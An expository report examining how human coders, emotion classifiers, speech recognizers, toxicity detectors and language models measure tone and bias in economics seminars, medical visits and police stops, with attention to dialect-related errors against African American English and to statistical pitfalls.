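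Women received 3.8 more questions per talk than men, or about 12% more. The gap was 2.4 questions after adjusting for the seminar series, the presenter's field and home institution, and the coder. Comparing talks within a series holds the department and much of the audience constant, just as comparing one officer's stops holds the officer constant. Most of the extra questions were clarifications and suggestions, which can help a speaker. Women did not receive more criticism, and questions did not take up significantly more of their time.

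The evidence of worse treatment therefore rests mainly on tone. Women received about 0.5 more negative questions per talk, and three quarters of these came from men. This is a large relative increase, since the published averages imply only about 1.1 negative ratings per talk. EUI (2026), an article from the European University Institute, reports a 44% increase in the study's later, published version.

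For the 84 talks that two coders attended, their counts of questions had a correlation of 0.92. That is strong agreement, but it covers only counts, not tone, and it can't reveal errors that both coders make. The coders could see whether the presenter was a woman, and many had volunteered at a conference on diversity. They were told to rate tone only when they thought it was warranted, which they did for about four of the 26 questions in a regular seminar and three of the 35 in a job talk. The gap could be produced just by coders failing to mark one patronizing question in every second talk by a man, while marking all of those put to women.

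Dupas and colleagues offer two main defences of their coders. Male and female coders found similar gaps in the number of questions, which makes the counts more credible. Most coders also showed an implicit bias against career women on a Harvard test of automatic associations. The test result is weaker evidence, because someone who associates women with family life can still be quick to notice a hostile question. A better check would be to have people rate transcribed questions without knowing the presenter's gender, much as the Oakland raters judged officers without knowing the driver's race.

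### Counting interruptions in recordings

The pandemic moved many seminars online and made recordings easy to obtain. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Seré, 2023) analyzed 1,712 economics seminars that organizers posted on YouTube between 2020 and 2022. A program worked out who was speaking when, predicted each speaker's sex from the voice, and counted every change of speaker as an interruption. Female presenters had 1.36 more interruptions per talk than male presenters, about 12% more. Women in the audience made slightly more of the extra interruptions than men did. People also talked over female presenters more persistently.

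In *Gender and Tone in Recorded Economics Presentations*, Handlan and Sheng (2023) analyzed 479 talks from the 2022 Summer Institute of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading conference. They report similar numbers of interruptions for men and women. In talks without a discussant (a person who formally comments on the paper), they estimate 1.7 more interruptions for women. The 95% interval is about −1.0 to 4.4, so the result is compatible with no gap and with a gap larger than the other studies found.

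The table also includes 443 talks that the 2019 coders observed at an earlier Summer Institute.

| Talks | Number | Scored by | Consent | Extra questions or interruptions for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University seminars, 2019 | 460 | Coders in the room | Not required | 3.8 (12%) |
| NBER conference, 2019 | 443 | Coders in the room | Study announced by email | 1.3 (9%), could be chance |
| Public online seminars, 2020–2022 | 1,712 | Program | Organizers had published the talks | 1.4 (12%) |
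| NBER conference, 2022 | 479 | Program, with people marking speakers' roles | Study announced, with an opt-out | 1.7 without a discussant, 0.0 with one; both could be chance |

The gap is 12% in both the hand-coded seminars and the online ones, which is encouraging. But each row covers different talks, so the match doesn't show that people and programs agree about a particular talk. A program that missed half of all interruptions at random would still find a 12% gap. To measure agreement, researchers would need coders and a program to score the same recordings.

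The teams later collaborated on *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Handlan and colleagues, 2026), which combined human judgment with audio processing across thousands of seminars, job talks and conference presentations. Within the same seminar series, women were interrupted more than men, including in a negative tone and mid-sentence. The gap remained after adjusting for presenter, paper and audience characteristics, which makes unequal treatment a more plausible explanation than differences in topic or attendance.

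The EUI article reports a different result for the institute's own economics department, where seven coders observed 72 seminars in 2025. They found no significant gender difference in the number or tone of questions, and the article concludes that the hostile treatment found in America probably does not extend to the institute. The sample is too small for that conclusion. At about 19 questions per seminar, 2.4% of them negative, the coders would have recorded only about 34 negative questions. If women gave a third of the talks and received negative questions at a rate 44% higher than men's, about 14 of the 34 would have gone to women, compared with 11 if there were no gap, and a difference of three questions could easily be due to chance.

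The institute also surveyed its junior researchers, 61% of whom said they often observed negative questions. The coders marked 2.4% of questions as negative, which at 19 questions per seminar is about one every two seminars. Someone who attends every week could reasonably call that "often", though the article treats the survey answer as a sharp departure from reality. Among female respondents, 80% believed that women were more likely than men to receive patronizing questions, compared with 33% of male respondents. This disagreement matters more for measurement, because if women and men also judge individual questions differently, the measured gap will depend on who does the coding, as respect ratings did in Los Angeles.

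### Scoring tone in men's and women's voices

Seré, like Handlan and Sheng, trained tone classifiers on short recordings of actors told to sound happy, angry, sad and so on. The instruction serves as the label, so nobody has to decide how the speaker felt. But an actor told to sound angry usually makes the anger obvious, whereas an annoyed professor may try to hide it. The actors in Handlan and Sheng's recordings also mostly had neutral American accents, so their models may misclassify tone in other accents, much as speech recognizers can make errors with dialects.

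Handlan and Sheng's program estimates the probability of each of six emotions in every five seconds of speech. On acted recordings it had not been trained on, it chose the right emotion 48.6% of the time for men and 52.7% for women, compared with 16.7% by chance. Seré's program was right 81.4% of the time on a partly different set of recordings, but that doesn't mean it works better in seminars. Two actresses supplied at least 2,000 of his roughly 8,500 recordings, and he seems to have split the data without keeping each actor's recordings together, so the same voices could be in both the training and test sets. A program can do well on such a test by learning how those two women sound when they act angry.

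Neither paper compares the scores with people's ratings of real seminar speech, and the averages look implausible. Speakers at the 2022 conference had an average probability of 30% for "happy", 29% for "angry" and only 8% for "neutral". Seré's averages are similar. Economists discussing their research are unlikely to sound angry more than three times as often as they sound neutral. The models are probably forcing ordinary seminar speech into categories that suit acted speech.

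Men and women differ in pitch, and a classifier can mislabel this difference as emotion. When Handlan and Sheng trained a model only on male actors and tested it on female ones, it overwhelmingly labelled the women as angry, happy or disgusted. They therefore trained separate models for men and women, which removed the obvious pattern of errors.

Separate models make it harder to compare men with women, though. Female presenters' "happy" scores were 11 percentage points higher than male presenters'. The women may have sounded happier, perhaps because women feel more pressure to be pleasant. But the model for women might give ordinary speech a higher "happy" score than the model for men. The models' similar accuracy on actors' speech can't rule this out, because two models can be wrong equally often but in different directions.

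Comparing how men speak to women and to other men avoids most of this problem, because the same model scores all the men. In talks without a discussant, men in the audience had "happy" scores 11.8 points lower when they spoke after a female presenter than after a male one. This is better evidence of different treatment. Even here, the two models can affect the result, because the regression adjusts for how happy the presenter had just sounded. Each extra point on the presenter's score went with 0.389 extra points on the audience member's. If the 11.2-point difference between female and male presenters came entirely from the models, the adjustment would create a false gap:

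0.389 × 11.2 = 4.4 points

That would be more than a third of the 11.8 points, though the exact figure would also depend on the other emotions in the regression.

Seré scored everyone's voice with one model. If the model scores women's voices inaccurately, female presenters' results will shift simply because more of their interruptions come from women. Seré also analyzed male and female interrupters separately, and both groups sounded angrier towards female presenters. These separate comparisons are more trustworthy than the combined one. Overlapping speech could still distort them, because the model may score a man talking over a woman differently from two men talking at once. Scoring only the seconds in which one person speaks would remove this error.

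Mistakes about a speaker's sex add to the problem. Seré's program identified it correctly in 91% of test recordings, and Handlan and Sheng's in 96.5%. If Handlan and Sheng's program misidentifies a woman as a man, it scores her with the model for men, which tends to label women's voices as angry. Presenters should rarely be misidentified, because the program uses the most common result across all of a speaker's five-second clips, but an audience member who asks one short question may provide only one or two clips.

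Even an accurate emotion classifier would miss much of what the human coders recorded. They could label a remark as both supportive and patronizing, for example when someone kindly answers a question for a presenter who could have answered it herself. A program that ignores the words might score that remark as happy. Studies of police officers' tone avoided some of these difficulties by having people rate the voices. Economists could also have people rate a few hundred real interruptions, then check whether the program's errors differ by the sex of the speaker or the presenter. They could also raise or lower the pitch of a recording and see whether its "angry" score changes.

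The human coders and both programs nevertheless found a less favorable tone towards women. Their agreement adds some support because they could be wrong for different reasons: the coders may have been influenced by knowing the presenter's gender, while the programs may have misread voices. The two programs were trained on some of the same recordings, so they count for less than two independent checks.

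### Social signals in medical visits

A doctor's manner can affect whether patients understand their treatment and trust the advice. *ConverSense*, a project on automated assessment of primary care visits, starts from the concern that implicit racial bias sometimes worsens this communication. Implicit bias means automatic associations with a group that a person may hold without endorsing. Training courses for doctors often lack specific feedback on a doctor's recent visits.

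The project looks for social signals, which are combinations of behavior that express a person's attitude to the other speakers. Programs can measure some of these behaviors directly. *Designing Communication Feedback Systems To Reduce Healthcare Providers’ Implicit Biases* lists tone of voice, posture, talking time and interruptions among the features in earlier systems. Some of those systems gave doctors feedback during the visit and others afterwards. None of the work it reviews had focused on implicit bias, so a system that detected interruptions could not necessarily detect bias.

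A social signal depends on both speakers, so comparing patients is difficult. Suppose a doctor talks for nine minutes in every visit. The doctor's share of the conversation is 50% if the patient also talks for nine minutes and 75% if the patient talks for three. A program might label the doctor as more dominant in the second visit, even though the doctor behaved the same way in both. If patients from one group say less because earlier doctors dismissed them, the program will find a disparity that this doctor did not cause. The doctor might still have a duty to draw quieter patients out, but that is a different claim from saying that the doctor treats them worse.

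### An implicit-bias test as the reference label

To train or check a bias detector, researchers need a reference label. One candidate is the Implicit Association Test, the type of test that the seminar coders took. In the race version, people sort faces and words as quickly as they can. In one round, they press the same key for white faces and pleasant words, and in another they press the same key for Black faces and pleasant words. The score is based on the difference in speed:

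score = (average time in the second round − average time in the first) / standard deviation of the times

For example, if the times were 900 and 750 milliseconds and the standard deviation were 300, the score would be 0.5, which indicates a faster association between white faces and pleasant words.

According to *Bias at the Bedside*, a review of research on minority patients, doctors with higher implicit-bias scores were more likely to use anxiety-related words, or pronouns that suggest dominance, with patients of another race. Patients also tended to have a less positive experience when doctors talked this way. But a doctor may say "worried" because a test result is worrying, and "We need to get your blood pressure down" can be an order or an offer to work together.

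The test's scores make poor training labels for individual visits because each doctor gets only one score. If 30 doctors each record 40 visits, researchers have 1,200 conversations but only 30 independent labels. As with the Los Angeles annotators, researchers would have to test the program on people who weren't in the training data. Otherwise, it could succeed just by recognizing each doctor's favorite phrases.

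Random error also limits how well any program can predict the test. If the reliability of each measure is the share of its variation that isn't random error, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the language score)

If the true correlation were 0.4 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 (invented for illustration), researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.24. A low correlation could therefore mean that the test is noisy, the language score is noisy, or bias has little effect on how doctors talk.

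Even a perfect prediction of a doctor's test score would be of limited use, since a hospital could give the doctor the test. Patients need to know whether the doctor treats them differently. Ramaswamy, Hung and colleagues (2024) write in *Ascertaining provider-level implicit bias in electronic health records* that there is no consensus on whether implicit bias predicts differences in care. Doctors with high scores may deliberately try to treat everyone equally, and a hospital routine may disadvantage some patients even when the doctor following it has a low score. The test is more useful as one check on a finished measure than as the target used to train it.

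### Patients' reports and health outcomes

Researchers can ask patients how a medical visit went and follow what happens to them afterward. Seminars mostly lack both kinds of evidence. *Examining the relationships among physician implicit bias, language, and Hispanic patient satisfaction* (Wolsiefer, Stone and colleagues, 2025) considers patients' satisfaction alongside the doctor's bias and language. Patients report their own satisfaction, whereas the seminar coders were told to ignore how the presenter took a question.

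Patients' ratings can also contain differential error. Someone who expects rudeness may give an ordinary visit 5 out of 5, while someone used to better treatment gives the same visit a 4. The ratings, and any program trained on them, would then hide unequal treatment. Outside observers could reveal this by rating a sample of the visits without knowing the patients' ratings.

Health outcomes are less subjective but further removed from the conversation. A patient's blood pressure also depends on age, diet and whether the patient can afford the medicine. Treatment decisions are closer to the doctor's conduct. In a pilot study, Ramaswamy and colleagues used written records, not conversations, to examine whether prostate cancer patients received equal treatment. A similar study of recorded visits could test whether a communication score predicts which patients get a recommended treatment, after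 adjusting for disease severity. For seminars, job offers and publications are a rougher equivalent. Dupas and colleagues collected data on both for the job candidates, but warn that what happens in a seminar may itself influence these outcomes.

Studies of medical visits can also come closer to an experiment than studies of economics seminars. Economists would struggle to have a man and a woman present the same paper to the same audience, but medical researchers can use standardized patients, who are actors trained to present the same symptoms and history to every doctor. *Bias at the Bedside* reports that in simulated visits, doctors with a pro-white implicit bias tended to communicate better with white standardized patients than with Black ones, especially when building rapport and gathering information. Differences in illness can't explain this result because the script is the same. The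 actors may still differ in warmth or confidence, so a study needs several from each group.

Seminars have their own advantages. The presenter's name, field and publications are usually public, and an online recording often records each speaker on a separate microphone. Medical conversations are private, and the doctor may turn away from the microphone to examine the patient. Outside researchers can check a program more easily on published seminars than on confidential visits.

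### Who agrees to be recorded

Asking for consent can change the result before anyone scores a conversation. The organizers of the 2022 conference told participants about the tone study and withheld the recordings of those who opted out. If people who tend to ask harsh questions avoided being recorded, or softened their questions because they knew about the study, the measured gap would be too small. Public seminars may have the same problem, since speakers know anyone can watch. Before the 2019 conference, the NBER emailed participants about the study and reminded them of its code of conduct. It also barred coders from marking questions as hostile or patronizing, so they could only record whether a question was collegial, constructive or valuable.

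The risk is greater in a clinic if doctors have to volunteer for a study of their own bias. Suppose 30% of doctors score one point lower on warmth towards Black patients than towards other patients, and the rest treat everyone equally. The average gap among all doctors is 0.30 points. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second agree to take part, the doctors who treat patients unequally make up an eighth of the sample, and the measured gap falls to about 0.13 points. Patients can also decline, and those who distrust doctors may be the most likely to.

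A clinic that already surveys all its patients could check for this by comparing past ratings of doctors who agreed to be recorded and doctors who refused. If the doctors who refused had larger racial gaps in their ratings, the recorded visits would probably understate the problem.

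## Speech recognizers and classifiers that treat dialects differently

Speech recognizers and text classifiers can make different mistakes with different dialects, just as the emotion classifiers in the seminar studies did with women's and men's voices. Much of the American research concerns African American English, which has its own consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are" ("she happy"), use "be" for something that happens regularly ("they be late"), and shorten the end of a word ("tes'" for "test"). Some African Americans never speak it, many switch in and out of it, and people who aren't African American use some of its features. A program that handles the dialect badly can report a racial disparity where there is none, or hide a real one.

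### Errors in transcribing Black speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The test used 2,141 clips each of Black and white speakers, matched by age, gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five recognizers had a large gap, ranging from 27% against 15% for Microsoft's to 45% against 23% for Apple's. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 41%.

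The gap was even larger among the worst transcripts. The error rate was above 50% in 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips. A researcher who discarded these transcripts would lose about 14 times as many clips of Black speakers as of white speakers.

Dialect seems to explain much of the gap. A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 of the clips. Speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used the most, about one for every five words, and had a median error rate of 38%. Those in Rochester, New York, used about one for every 21 words and had a median of 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. But all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California, so regional accents may account for part of the difference. The Princeville interviews were also older and recorded on cassette tape.

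Koenecke and colleagues separated pronunciation from word choice by comparing short phrases that Black and white speakers had both said, such as "and my mother was a". Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. Since the words were the same, the researchers concluded that the recognizers handled Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm poorly, probably because developers had trained them on too little audio from Black speakers. They inferred this cause from the errors and did not test it by retraining a recognizer.

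Mojarad and Tang (2026) found that grammar also affects recognition errors in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. They ran five openly available models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. When a speaker left out "is" or "are", the utterance's word error rate was 10 to 14 points higher. Shortened word endings raised it by about three points at most. The two studies are compatible because grammatical features are much rarer than pronunciation features. The clips that Koenecke and colleagues coded averaged 47 words, with about 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features per clip.

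The overall error rate can also be a poor guide to which errors matter. If a speaker says "she happy" and the recognizer outputs "she is happy", the error rate is 50%, although the meaning is intact. Shortened word endings barely change the error rate for the whole utterance, but in all five models they lowered the odds that the recognizer got the shortened word right. Such an error is serious if a study depends on detecting a word like "arrest".

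Mojarad and Tang tested small models and had no white comparison group, so their study doesn't show how large the racial gap is in the best current recognizers. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared recognizers directly on the speech of Black and white patients, using recorded conversations with nurses at home. With Amazon's general transcription service, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. A program that scored those visits from the transcripts would have a much less reliable record of what Black patients said.

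Newer recognizers do not necessarily close such gaps. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The gap between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors averaged between 9 and 26 points, depending on the recordings, and shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical one, and the study covered regional and second-language accents, not African American English. Still, the results count against the assumption that larger models alone will solve the problem. Developers may not notice these gaps, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports accounted for a range of accents.

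### Harmless tweets labelled offensive

Even with a perfect transcript, the program that scores the text can treat dialects differently. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with this example and traces it to the labelled tweets that researchers use to train such detectors.

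They trained one classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. Another program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly applied its main label for bad language, which was "offensive" in the first collection and "abusive" in the second.

| Training collection | Dialect of the test tweets | Wrongly given the label | Overall accuracy |
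|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | African American English | 46.3% | 94.3% |
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | White-aligned English | 9.0% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | African American English | 26.0% | 81.4% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | White-aligned English | 4.5% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it flagged almost half of the tweets in that dialect that annotators had not called offensive. Both figures can be true only if annotators had called at least 88% of the African American English test tweets offensive. A program that flags nearly everything will usually be right on such a set.

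That imbalance probably comes partly from how the collection's creators found the tweets. They searched for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and annotators labelled 77% of the resulting tweets offensive. Such a search finds friendly uses of those words along with insults but misses most ordinary conversation in the dialect, so the training data contains few harmless examples. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five collections.

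When Sap and colleagues applied the first classifier to new tweets, it rated 38.7% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 18.5% in white-aligned English. In another set, where users had reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. A smaller gap by race than by dialect makes sense if the classifier responds to dialect, because many Black users' tweets contain little African American English. Both comparisons assume that the groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the researchers say they did not test.

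The annotators were another possible cause, because someone who doesn't know a dialect may mistake a greeting for an insult. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking three separate groups of workers to label the same 1,351 tweets. One group got no extra information, another saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the results for tweets in African American English.

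| Information given to annotators | "Could offend anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Telling annotators about the dialect reduced the share of tweets they thought could offend someone by about nine percentage points. It had no statistically significant effect on whether they were offended themselves, while information about race did. But the experiment doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about 75% of the workers were white. Annotators who know that a tweet is in a dialect may also still not understand it. Ignorance of the dialect isn't the only cause of biased labels, either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist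 beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that detect emotion in text on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, only African American annotators fluent in the dialect decided the reference labels. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of these tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made that mistake much less often overall, but 2.8 times as often in the dialect-heavy tweets as in the others. It was also four times as likely to miss joy in the dialect-heavy tweets.

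The study's dialect score counted some uses of profanity, so the dialect-heavy tweets probably contained more swearing. A program that treats every swear word as anger would produce a gap even if it handled the dialect's grammar perfectly. The study also had only three annotators fluent in the dialect, and its tweets dated from 2010 to 2014. For research on police stops, though, the cause of the gap may matter less than its effect. If a driver swears without anger and the program labels him angry, the transcript will seem to show provocation that never happened.

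### Language models that judge the speaker

Researchers in the offensive-language studies could check the labelled examples for bias, but a researcher who simply prompts a large language model has none to inspect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families for associations learned in training.

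The researchers adapted the matched-guise method, in which people listen to different dialects or languages and judge the speakers. They took tweets in African American English and versions in standard English with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They placed each one in a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives that might come next:

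association with the dialect = average of log(probability after the dialect version / probability after the standard version)

If the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the model associates rudeness with the dialect. The researchers also used unmatched tweets, which are more realistic but may differ in topic.

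GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all favorable, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". A model can therefore pass a bias test that mentions race and still rate a driver as ruder because of how the driver speaks.

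In another experiment, the models judged defendants in hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence. According to the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. No court would decide a case this way, and the percentages combine matched and unmatched tweets. The experiment is still relevant to measurement because a model rating hostility from a transcript also has to judge someone based on their words.

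Hofmann and colleagues attribute the associations to text from the web, which includes mocking imitations of the dialect. Developers filter out much openly racist text and train models to avoid racist statements, but neither step targets dialect prejudice. Larger models processed African American English better but had stronger negative associations with it. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that the models were not just reacting to dialects in general or to any departure from standard English.

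Filtering training data may make the problem worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, and that automated quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. A toxicity filter that mistakes harmless dialect for abuse would leave the next language model with fewer harmless examples of that dialect to learn from.

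Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are now old, but later models have similar problems. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, including politeness, rudeness, calmness and aggression. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard version almost always had higher average scores for good traits and lower ones for bad traits. The differences were mostly small to moderate. Articulation had one of the largest, with an average difference within pairs of 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of those differences.

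The gaps generally grew when the models received both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Asking a model which of two conversations is more respectful may therefore strengthen the effect of dialect. Having the model rate each conversation separately is safer, though it doesn't remove the bias.

Naming the dialects in side-by-side prompts widened the gap further for two of the models. Similar information had made human annotators more lenient, so researchers can't assume it will help a model too. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions the same scores. When Llama rated tweets separately, the training reduced the gap for some traits but widened it for rudeness and aggression, two of the traits most relevant to police encounters. All three models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

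### How unequal errors change a comparison

Suppose a classifier labels drivers as hostile or not, and 20% of drivers in both racial groups really are hostile. The classifier catches 80% of them in each group, but wrongly labels 5% of the other white drivers and 15% of the other Black drivers. The measured rate combines the correct labels and the false ones:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

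White drivers: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.20

Black drivers: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.28

The study would report that 28% of Black drivers and 20% of white drivers were hostile, although the true rate is 20% in both groups. Among 1,000 drivers in each group, the classifier correctly labels 160 as hostile, but it also wrongly labels 120 Black drivers and 40 white drivers as hostile. The figure for white drivers is right only because the 40 false labels happen to offset the 40 hostile drivers whom the classifier missed. With samples of this size, the eight-point gap is more than four times its standard error, so a significance test would make it look conclusive.

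As with forecasts of escalation, false labels distort the results more when the behavior is rare. If only 2% of drivers in each group were hostile, the measured rate would be 16.3% for Black drivers and 6.5% for the other group, so Black drivers would seem two and a half times as likely to be hostile.

A false gap in drivers' behavior can hide bias in officers' conduct. Researchers often want to compare officers' respect towards drivers who behaved alike, so they might control for the hostility label. Among the drivers labelled hostile in the first example, 43% of the Black drivers and 20% of the white drivers were not hostile. Officers who respond to real hostility would then speak more respectfully, on average, to the Black drivers in this group than to the white drivers. This could offset some or all of the disrespect the study was trying to find.

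Missed cases can hide a gap more directly. Suppose a program counts how often people refuse a search, and the true rates are 20% for white civilians and 30% for Black civilians. The false-positive rate is 5% for both groups, but the recognizer garbles more of the Black civilians' words, so sensitivity is 80% for white civilians and 55% for Black civilians:

White civilians: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.20

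Black civilians: 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.20

The ten-point difference disappears. If the error rates had been the same for both groups, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the measured gap would have been 7.5 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

### Checking error rates by group

The formula requires the sensitivity and false-positive rate for each group. Researchers can estimate both by having people label a random sample of conversations from each group and comparing those labels with the program's. The tweets that Sap and colleagues studied show that overall accuracy is not enough.

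Small samples can miss an important difference. If people check 100 non-hostile drivers per group, and the program wrongly labels five white drivers and 15 Black drivers as hostile, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points. With 400 drivers per group and the same error rates, the interval would be about 6 to 14 points. If hostility is rare, researchers also need a very large random sample to find enough hostile drivers to estimate sensitivity.

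The check also can't reveal mistakes that the annotators and the program share. Annotators who know the dialect can reduce this risk, and the same people should label both groups' conversations. Researchers can also use human labels to correct the results statistically, but biased labels would distort the correction too.

Racial averages can also conceal problems. In the study by Koenecke and colleagues, testing only Black speakers from Rochester would have revealed little wrong with the recognizers, but the error rate for speakers in Princeville was about twice as high. Researchers should check that transcripts are accurate for the words their measure depends on. Koenecke and colleagues removed swear words and fillers such as "um" before calculating error rates, and left out passages with interruptions. That was reasonable for comparing recognizers, but a study of police encounters may depend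 on those words and passages.

### Rewriting the same content in another dialect

A matched rewrite tests whether dialect affects a program's score, and it doesn't require a correct label. Researchers replace dialect phrases with standard ones, as they could do with the New York transcripts, and score the text again. If the score changes, the program is responding to the wording, not to what happened.

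Rewriting dialect phrases in everyone's transcripts could show how much of a measured gap comes from dialect. Suppose the average probability of a stop in New York were 29% for Black civilians and 20% for white civilians. If the rewriting lowered the figure for Black civilians to 25% and left the other unchanged, dialect phrasing would account for four of the nine percentage points. The New York researchers ran a check with a model trained only on encounters with Black civilians, but it could not separate the effect of dialect in this way.

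The result depends on what the rewrite changes besides dialect. "I saw him yesterday" also removes the swear word. Replacing "they be late" with "they are late" loses the meaning that they are regularly late. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions of the 2,019 tweets, and they may also have tidied the spelling, softened the tone or removed slang. A program that favors formal writing could then seem biased against African American English even if it treats all casual text the same way.

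Researchers can test for this by asking the same writers to paraphrase casual standard English without changing the dialect. If those paraphrases change the scores just as much, the editing is responsible. Writers who know both dialects could also translate standard English into African American English. Rudeness scores should then rise if bias against the dialect is the cause. Separate versions that change only the grammar, only the spelling or only the swear words would show which feature affects the scores most.

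A rewrite can't show which score is correct. Both scores may be wrong, and they may match only because the program misses hostility in both versions. Written rewrites also leave out pronunciation, so they can't test a speech recognizer. People who speak both dialects could record the same conversations in each to test one. Koenecke and colleagues did something similar by comparing identical phrases, but different people said them, in different places and on different equipment.

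### Scoring only the person being judged

The simplest precaution in a study of officers is to score only what officers say, so that a driver's "ain't got nothing" can't raise the score. The Oakland researchers did this with human transcripts, which is one reason their respect score is less vulnerable to drivers' dialect than New York's "stop-like" score, which used everyone's words.

With automatic transcripts, the precaution depends on accurate speaker labels. If the program attributes 10% of drivers' lines to the officer, some of the drivers' dialect will still affect the score. Even if this error is equally common for every group, the mislabeled lines will contain more African American English in stops of Black drivers. Researchers should therefore check speaker labels by hand in a sample from each group and see whether correcting them changes the gap.

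Leaving out the driver's words also removes context, as it did in the study of officers' tone, so researchers should score the officer's words with and without the driver's preceding line. If the racial gap appears only when the driver's line is included, either dialect or a real difference in the conversations could explain it. Rewriting that line in another dialect while keeping its meaning would help separate the two explanations.

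This approach doesn't help when the person being judged speaks the dialect. Some officers speak African American English, and software that rates professionalism could mark them down for phrases that the people they stop find friendly. A department that uses such scores would need to compare error rates among its officers as well as among drivers.

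## Language-model labels in statistical analysis

Human labels are expensive, as the Los Angeles project found, but a language model can label the transcripts of a thousand stops quickly and cheaply. Many researchers now have a model label their texts and then run a regression on its labels as if people had supplied them. The results can be wrong even when most of the labels are right.

### Language models against human annotators

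Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli made a well-known early case for this practice in 2023, when they found that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers on several tasks with political texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as annotators or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the practice at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 disregarded validation.

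More recent comparisons use a harder test than matching crowd workers. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had OpenAI models predict how about 10,000 baseball fans had rated their experience of a game from 0 to 10, using the comments each fan wrote afterward. The best combination of prompt and model, which used GPT-4.1, came within one point for 69% of fans. The task was made easier by the concentration of high ratings. About half the fans answered 9 or 10, so a program that always guessed 9 would be within one point for all of them and for everyone who answered 8.

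The newer GPT-5.2 came within one point in only 67% of cases. But Hong and colleagues seem to have designed the prompt around GPT-4.1's earlier mistakes, so the comparison may favor the older model. All three researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose software ran the test.

Accuracy depended far more on the text than on the model. Apart from a smaller model that did worse, every combination predicted the rating to within one point for 83% to 86% of clearly positive comments, but for only about 43% of comments that mentioned problems such as long lines. Fans who complained about the parking often still had a good time, and the predictions for them were too low. Predicting how drivers felt about a stop would be similarly difficult, because a transcript leaves out much of what shaped their opinion.

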